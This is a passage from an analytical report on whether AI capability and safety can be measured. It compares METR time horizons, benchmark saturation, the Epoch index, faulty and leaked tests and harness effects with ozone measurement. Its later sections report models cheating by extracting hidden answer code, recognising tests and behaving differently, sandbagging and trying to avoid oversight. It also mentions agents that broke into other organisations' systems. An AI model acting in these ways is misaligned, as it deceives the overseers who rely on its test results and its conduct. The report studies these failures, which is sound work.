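Research on other kinds of scientific advice also suggests that accuracy is not enough. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues studied water management, farming research, fisheries and forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific. They found that information tends to influence decisions only if its users see it as salient (relevant to a choice they face), credible (scientifically sound) and legitimate (produced by a fair process that considered their interests). Being strong on two of these does not make up for being seriously weak on the third. Governments largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it covered questions they were not asking. The UN climate panel took great care over credibility, but developing countries questioned its early work because so few of their scientists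 took part.

Improving one quality can damage another. If officials help choose the questions, the answers become more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect political interference. This problem was severe for fallout counts, because the agency that published many of them also tested the bombs. International relations scholars have reason to expect such suspicion in general, because governments assume that other governments use information to gain an advantage, as Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) summarise in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*.

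The same team's *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) repeats the finding, and *Volcano alert level systems* reports that it drew on more than 30 case studies, a broader base than the ozone story alone. However, Cash and colleagues say that the necessary level of each quality varies between issues and over time, and they do not say what that level is, so after a failure an analyst can nearly always find a quality that was too low. The three terms are therefore more useful as a checklist for designing a measurement than for predicting whether anyone will act on it.

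### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

| Danger | Reading before the main action | Who had to change | Alternatives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Yes, with the cause unproven | A few large producers and their customers | Ready for some uses | Limits in 1987, later a phase-out |
| Fallout | Yes, with harm at low doses disputed | Three governments at first | Underground tests | Partial test ban in 1963 |
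| Carbon dioxide | Yes, with the amount of warming uncertain | Nearly everyone | Costly or missing for many uses | Emissions still rising |
| Recombinant DNA | No | One scientific field | Weakened bacteria and safer laboratories | A pause, then rules |
| Year 2000 fault | No, but a repeatable test of the fault | Owners of affected computers | Repair or replacement | Repairs by the deadline |

Five cases chosen for their fame can still refute a universal claim, because one exception is enough. Carbon dioxide shows that a clear, checkable reading does not guarantee adequate action. Asilomar shows that people can act without one, at least when the action requires little sacrifice and a small profession can take it alone. In 2026, OpenAI made a significant sacrifice without an agreed reading of danger when it decided to pause some training after its agents broke into other organisations' systems.

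We can't tell from these cases how much a reading raises the chance of action, because too much else differed between them. Carbon dioxide is the only case where action was slow, but it is also the only one where nearly everybody had to change, alternatives were expensive and most of the benefit of any country's effort went to others. A company that repaired its computers, by contrast, protected itself. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2008) makes a similar argument about the two treaties. The United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, but its estimates for greenhouse gases were very different, and it supported the Montreal treaty and fought the Kyoto one. The lawyer Daniel Magraw objected that Sunstein played down the differences between the two problems and trusted cost-benefit analysis too much. Even if Sunstein is right, measurement contributed to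 the decision, because estimating the benefit of saving ozone requires knowing what its loss would do.

Hindsight also distorts the sample of cases. Historians write about dangers that people averted or are still arguing over, and there is no list of warnings that had no measurements behind them and led to no action. A fair test would need such a list, with the costs and the number of producers recorded for each case.

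On this evidence, readings are helpful but not decisive. They helped most clearly after governments had committed to act, when measurements led governments to tighten the ozone treaty and helped them enforce it. AI resembles the CFC industry in that a few companies build the most advanced systems, but those companies have no harmless substitute to sell. A trusted measure of AI danger might therefore do little to start costly action, but more to help governments set limits and check compliance once they had decided to act.

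## Scores and trends that measure AI capability

A government that wanted to set a numerical limit on AI development would have to choose a measure of capability, since nobody has a direct measure of the danger. The best known is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes it as a chart. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that publications covering AI cite it regularly and that engineers and businesspeople repost it constantly.

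Capability is only one of the causes of misuse and loss of control. It matters because a system that can't finish a long piece of work can't carry out a long attack. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) treats alignment, roughly how far a system does what people intend, as a separate curve that is also rising, but too slowly for the stakes. Two models with the same time horizon could differ greatly in how likely they are to misbehave.

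### Timing people, then testing models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon with 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. A much longer one, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours.

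The researchers first worked out how long each task takes a person. They hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience, gave them the same tools as the models, and paid bonuses for success and speed. METR staff did the shortest tasks. The team used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people finish in 30 and 120 minutes, the length is 60 minutes. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length themselves.

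Each model then attempted each task about eight times. Every run counts as a success or a failure, so a model that gets most of the way through a long task usually earns nothing for it. Success falls steadily as tasks get longer. Across all the models, the logarithm of human time accounts for about 83% of the variation in average success between tasks. The researchers describe this fall with a logistic curve for each model:

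p = 1 / [1 + (t / h)^β]

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which p is one half) and β is the steepness of the curve. Fitting the curve to the model's successes and failures gives the values of h and β.

### What the curve shows for Claude Opus 4.5

On the original tasks, METR gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, or 4 hours 49 minutes, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two numbers determine the slope. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so:

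(289 / 27)^β = 4, which gives β = ln 4 / ln 10.7 = 1.386 / 2.371 = 0.58

Doubling a task's length therefore multiplies the odds of success by 2^(−0.58), or about 0.67. The curve gives Opus 4.5 a 71% chance on a one-hour task and a 43% chance on an eight-hour one. Taken literally, it also gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

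The wide gap between 27 and 289 minutes means that task length was only a rough guide to what Opus 4.5 could do. It failed some short tasks and completed some long ones. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of completing every task of that length.

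Which of the two horizons matters more depends on the use. A company that leaves a model to work unsupervised needs high reliability, so the 80% figure is more useful to it. For an attacker who can try repeatedly and tell when an attempt has worked, a success rate far below 50% may be good enough.

The choice of success rate also affects how fast progress appears to be. Kwa and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, time horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and about 15 minutes at 80%. METR's figures for GPT-5 that August were 137 and 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by only two minutes. But by early 2026 the 80% horizon had reached four hours with Claude Mythos Preview, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

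### The series and its doubling times

In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which uses a larger set of 228 tasks, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table shows some of the models that led when they were released.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (minutes) | 95% interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
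| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

In March 2026 METR lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20% after correcting a statistical mistake. The corrected horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours.

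The horizon has grown quickly, but the estimated rate depends on where the trend line starts. Kwa and colleagues found that it doubled every 212 days between 2019 and early 2025, with an interval of 171 to 249 days. On the larger set of tasks, METR found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. A horizon that doubles every 212 days grows about 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold. After a year, a 12-hour horizon would reach about 40 hours at the slower rate and about 200 hours at the faster one.

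The faster rates come from fewer models over a shorter period, so they are easier to distort, but they have predicted 2026 better. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher revisits their own forecast, made when Opus 4.5 was in the lead, that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 was halfway there within two and a half months.

### When the long tasks ran out

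METR can locate a model's 50% point only if the model fails many tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the larger set, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those; the other lengths were estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* counts 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. A slightly better model would fail so few tasks that the curve could cross 50% almost anywhere beyond the longest ones. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It also described its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

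METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The team had added much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

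METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement, and they did much worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models heavily on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. METR's original tasks were all of that kind, so the old chart tracked the work at which models were improving fastest.

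Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a situation that keeps changing. Each additional feature lowered AI models' success rate by about eight percentage points. The average task had about three of these features, whereas writing a good research paper would have nine to fifteen. But success rose as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, which suggests that messiness delays progress more than it stops it.

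### Whether a minute keeps its meaning

METR measures AI time horizons in minutes, a unit at least as well defined as the Dobson unit, which measures ozone as a thickness of gas. But a time horizon also depends on which tasks METR chose and which people it timed.

METR's estimates for OpenAI's o3 include 94 minutes on the original tasks, 78 minutes on the same tasks with different testing software, and 121 minutes on the larger set. The peer-reviewed version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives about 110. These estimates all lie within the stated margins of error, but they vary much more than the readings from the two types of ozone instrument, which differed by 4%.

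The larger set of tasks also changed older readings. GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% for one version and 57% for another, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. Ozone scientists have also revised old readings, but always to measure the same physical quantity more accurately. METR accepts that its new tasks slightly changed the quantity it was estimating, but considers the improvement worth it.

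Equal steps on the scale aren't equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

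The human times are another weak point. Nearly half the human attempts at the longer tasks failed, and METR ignores failures when it calculates a task's length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that including them raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's professionals were systematically faster or slower than typical ones, by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis, because an error that affects all models equally cancels out of the trend. The horizon is therefore better for comparing models than for setting a legal limit at, say, 40 hours.

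### Benchmarks that reach their ceiling

An ordinary benchmark score has a different defect, which is that it can't go above 100%. In July 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5% of them. In June 2026 Epoch issued a corrected set with 43 problems, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that month, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that Astra had gone on to solve the last problem no AI had solved and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated, 14 months after its release.

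A benchmark score becomes less sensitive to improvement long before it reaches 100%. On a logistic curve, an improvement that would raise one model's score from 50% to 62% raises another's from 97.6% to only 98.5%, a gain of less than half a problem on a 43-problem test. Researchers then have to write a harder test and start a new record, whereas the ozone readings at Halley have formed a single series since 1957.

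An average of many tests is hard to compare over time if the tests keep changing. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, was using version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index in September 2026, when the leading score was 58. By late November it was on version 5.0.1, and several leading models were tied at 62, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The four-point difference doesn't show how much the models had improved.

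### Putting benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a more careful attempt at a continuous series. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, and assume that:

score = 1 / [1 + e^(−α(C − D))]

A computer then looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks, one easy and one hard. A model scores 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. Since ln(0.88 / 0.12) is about 2, the model is 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 2 units below the hard one's, so the benchmarks are 4 units apart. If an older model scores 50% on the easy benchmark and a newer one scores 50% on the hard benchmark, the newer model must be 4 units more capable, even though the two were never scored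 on the same benchmark.

This works only if enough models have informative scores on both benchmarks, and it assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 142 for o1 in December 2024, and to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the rate nearly doubled in April 2024, to about 15 points a year. Epoch's September 2026 estimate is 14 points a year since September 2024, so progress on this measure has been fast but steady.

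Each new result slightly changes the estimates for every model. For example, o1's score is 142.3 in one of Epoch's tables and 142.7 in a later one. That difference equals about ten days of progress at the current rate, so the ECI has been much more stable than the time horizon.

The two measures agree fairly well. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 ECI points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, close to METR's 131 days for models since 2023. The rule is itself derived from METR's horizons, so this match is weaker support than it seems.

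Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all such scales because nobody has shown that one point on an AI index always represents the same gain in ability, as one degree Celsius always represents the same rise in temperature. Companies and their critics are now arguing about whether progress has doubled in speed. If Lewis is right, an index can show that one model is better than another, but a score that rises twice as fast doesn't show that ability is growing twice as fast.

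### How much AI research AI does

The heads of AI companies and many of their critics worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little or no human help. Capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could test them. The companies have begun to publish figures on how close they are to recursive self-improvement.

OpenAI tracks how often its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, succeed at the work its researchers give them. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that they now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing the code that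 runs finished models. OpenAI warns that employees may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

Naam compares such figures with the benchmark trends and concludes that the trends are badly misleading. By his calculation, AI reaches 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Much of this gap may come from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. When METR tested people on repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If OpenAI's researchers know their own work equally well, this difference would reduce the 33-fold gap at OpenAI to roughly two- to sevenfold.

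Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trends predict. A fixed difference between contractors and staff can't explain this, but employees giving better models harder work could. OpenAI would have to give every new model the same sample of real tasks to find out whether harder work explains the slow growth.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. The figure is based on ratings rather than a success rate, and Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make them. Claude may judge its own contribution too generously or too harshly, and the standard may change if Anthropic replaces the model that does the rating. The company also has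 an interest in the result, since a high figure may impress investors and a low one may reassure regulators.

After examining Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026, METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added unreleased models. People outside the company could not have calculated the higher figure.

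In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a far higher estimate, saying the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, but the estimate doesn't necessarily contradict the other result. If AI made half of a research project go 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole project would go about 1.8 times as fast.

METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR also acknowledges that the in-house index covers only work that is easy to check. It adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent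 pace look faster than it is.

Outsiders can't settle this disagreement because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. It did so on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR admitted the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

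## Why AI test scores can mislead

Even when a test and its results are fully public, the score can be wrong. The answer key may contain mistakes, the model's training data may have included the answers, or the software around the model may limit its performance. Ozone instruments had comparable faults, but unlike ozone, a model can also cheat or behave differently because it detects that it is being tested.

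### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers long used to report coding ability. Each problem comes from a real bug in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets the bug report and the code and writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI chose the 500 problems in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed by three engineers.

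Those reviewers missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that an older model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the problems, was a check that required details missing from the problem description. For example, one check required a function named get_annotation, so a correct repair using any other name would fail. Another 18.8% had checks for extra features that the description left out.

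These faults affect 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. A model that solved all the problems except these would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

Leaked answers raise scores. The original repairs are public, and developers train their models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems over 15 rounds. All three models reproduced details of original repairs, and Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Because faulty checks lower a score and leaks raise it, nobody can tell from a score of 80% whether the model's true ability is higher or lower.

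In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

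Roughly 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, so a model that failed all of them could score no higher than about 70%. The leading model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those tasks had checks so lax that incomplete repairs passed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied answers from the projects' histories.

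OpenAI benefits when it says that a task its models fail is broken. But its audits are more believable because they also found errors that inflate scores, including leaks of test material to its own model.

Even tests written by experts can contain such errors. Mathematicians wrote the problems in FrontierMath, but in May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The final count, after people checked them, was higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, or 42% of the original 350. In the hardest tier, 19 of the 50 problems were corrected or deleted. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports Epoch's finding that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same. The old scores were therefore a poor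 measure of how much mathematics a model could do, though still a reasonable guide to which model was better.

Some leaks barely change a test score. After publishing its results for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model had reached 11 answers in unintended ways on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still got eight right. Its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

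The best remedy is to have experts write new tasks and keep them private, which is slow and expensive. Checking tests for faults is getting cheaper, though, because AI models are now good at it.

### Two scores on the same day

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of simple, unfamiliar games without instructions. A player must work out the rules and the goal, and scores better by using fewer moves. People can solve all of the games.

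The difference came from the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserved the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

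| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than at maximum effort in the standard harness. OpenAI had explained the likely reason in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard harness discarded a model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Changing both settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

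Both of Astra's scores are real, but they measure different things. The 62.7% shows how it compares with other companies' models under the same conditions, and the 99.9% shows how well it plays with the memory features that OpenAI built for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that many reports, including TNW's own, mistakenly compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, an eightfold increase instead of a thirteenfold one.

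The higher score is usually more relevant for judging danger, because an attacker will use the best harness available. Testers try to draw out a model's best performance, which they call elicitation. Poor elicitation can make a capable model look weak, and a better harness may appear months after a test. A test that is free of leaks and cheating therefore shows only the minimum a model can do.

ARC Prize now publishes both results with clear labels, which prevents confusion but does not produce a single reading. Two ozone instruments side by side should give the same reading, because there is only one amount of ozone overhead. Astra's scores differ by 37 percentage points even though neither is an error.

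### When a model cheats

METR's time horizon also depends on what counts as completing a task. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In June 2026, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness (METR, 2026). In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

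| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| Discard the attempt | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| Count as success | Over 270 | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. Even at the fastest rate METR had estimated, one doubling every 89 days, that much progress would take over a year. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was then over four months old.

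None of the three ways to score cheating is clearly right. METR normally counts it as failure, but a model that cheats might have been able to do the work honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with programming it never did, although finding an unintended way in is a valuable skill for an attacker. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which made the interval very wide.

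METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. That was a sensible judgement, but because METR relied on the trend to interpret the measurement, the measurement could not serve as an independent test of the trend.

Fixing the bugs would help, and clearer instructions might too, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. But a decline in detected cheating would be hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misconduct was so easy to spot. It would worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, because that model might have learned to evade detection.

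### When a model recognises the test

Physical gauges rely on the thing being measured not responding to the purpose of the measurement. Ozone absorbs the same ultraviolet light whether or not a government will act on the reading. Measuring something can still disturb it, as when a cold thermometer slightly cools water, but this effect follows known laws, so scientists can correct for it.

A test of an AI model's conduct assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 runs. If the sample is fair, then by a standard statistical rule, testers can be 95% confident that the model's rate of harmful acts is below 3/1,000, or 0.3%. But if the model recognises 800 of the runs as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 200 provide evidence about ordinary use, and the limit rises to 3/200, or 1.5%. If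 it recognises all 1,000, the test provides no such evidence.

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness." The simplest way to measure it is to count how often the model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites two figures from 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being tested in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures come from different tests, so they do not form a trend.

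System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, show that the problem continued in 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called the rates of awareness "significant, and not always verbalized", so counting what a model writes gives only a lower limit on how often it recognizes a test. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the model mentioned tests less than its predecessor but could often distinguish them from real use without saying so. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* points out that two of Anthropic's measures for that model moved in opposite directions.

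Li and colleagues asked 12 models directly which of 746 records came from tests and which came from real use. There were 413 test records and 333 real ones. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. These scores measure what models can detect when asked, which may differ from what they notice unprompted.

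This measurement has its own errors. A poor choice of questions lowered a model's result by up to 0.08. All the models tended to rate conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. Which model wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in ratings, when ideally it would explain none.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Schoen and colleagues in which reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions. It also cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found little effect on the answers of several openly available models. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in some cases more likely to misbehave after Anthropic suppressed its tendency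 to mention tests. Anthropic reported only modest effects for Opus 4.8. The size of the effect evidently depends on the model and the test.

The error can also go in either direction. A model might behave well because someone is checking, or badly because it has worked out that it is in a simulation where nothing has consequences. Testers could correct for an error whose direction and size were constant and known, but they cannot correct for this one.

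Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, would distort capability scores in a similar way. Van der Weij and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, showed that models can selectively do badly on tests when told to. There is less evidence that they do it unprompted. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex has reportedly sandbagged occasionally, but these reports are not enough to estimate how much sandbagging lowers scores in general. Developers and outside testers have also reported that some models occasionally try to avoid human oversight.

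One remedy is to make tests more like real use. Another is to look in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that found such signals, and others in which altering them changed how often a model complied with harmful requests. This approach is promising, but it requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders usually lack for the most advanced systems. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds that researchers previously had no way to confirm, case by case, that a model had recognised a test without saying so.

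### Whether a test measures what its name says

A test can measure the wrong thing even if its answer key is correct, nothing has leaked and the model is honest. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the quality the test is meant to measure. It is hardly in doubt for total ozone in Dobson units, because the reading and the quantity are both amounts of ozone. It is much harder to establish for tests of "reasoning" or "safety".

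In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some that may influence decisions more than academic ones.

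Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether the benchmarks measure what they are meant to. If two benchmarks measure the same quality, they should rank the models in a similar order. Capability benchmarks mostly did, but tests of reasoning agreed with tests of knowledge about as well as with each other. This gives some support to scales such as Epoch's that sum up a model's ability in one number, but it also means a "reasoning" score may reveal little about reasoning in particular.

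Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models quite differently, and some correlated more closely with general capability than with each other. In one question from BBQ, a widely reported test of bias, a man and a woman both go to the gym, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model may pick the man, but so may a model that reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other tests of bias. A company could therefore report falling bias when its model had only become better at reasoning.

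Desai and colleagues reasonably caution that weak agreement among tests does not prove the tests are bad, because safety may consist of several separate qualities. If it does, no single safety score could serve as an indicator. They suggest that benchmark designers run their benchmarks on many models and check which existing tests the results agree with.

### Physical instruments failed too

A defender of AI testing can reply that physical measurements also went wrong and that scientists corrected them. The false South Pole reading delayed NASA's confirmation of the ozone hole, but nobody concluded that ozone could not be measured. The comparison holds well for faulty tasks, and repairing them is a sign that the field is learning to measure. Epoch could check its answers against mathematics, just as a station can check its instrument against a better one. When METR expanded its task set in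 January 2026, it removed 15 old tasks and updated 53.

The comparison is weaker here because NASA resolved its doubts with corrected measurements from the ground, while METR had no independent way to find Sol's true time horizon. Corrections to AI tests also go out of date quickly. A Dobson instrument can stay in service for decades, so a careful calibration remains useful for a long time, but SWE-bench Pro went from hard to nearly solved in eight months, before OpenAI published its audit.

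The comparison with ozone readings does not hold when a model recognises that it is being tested. Newer models are better at telling tests from real use, so the resulting error in test scores may grow as models become more capable. NASA's satellite software flagged the readings it could not handle, but a model that recognises a test may show no sign of this in anything it writes.

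## Experiments that link AI capability to harm

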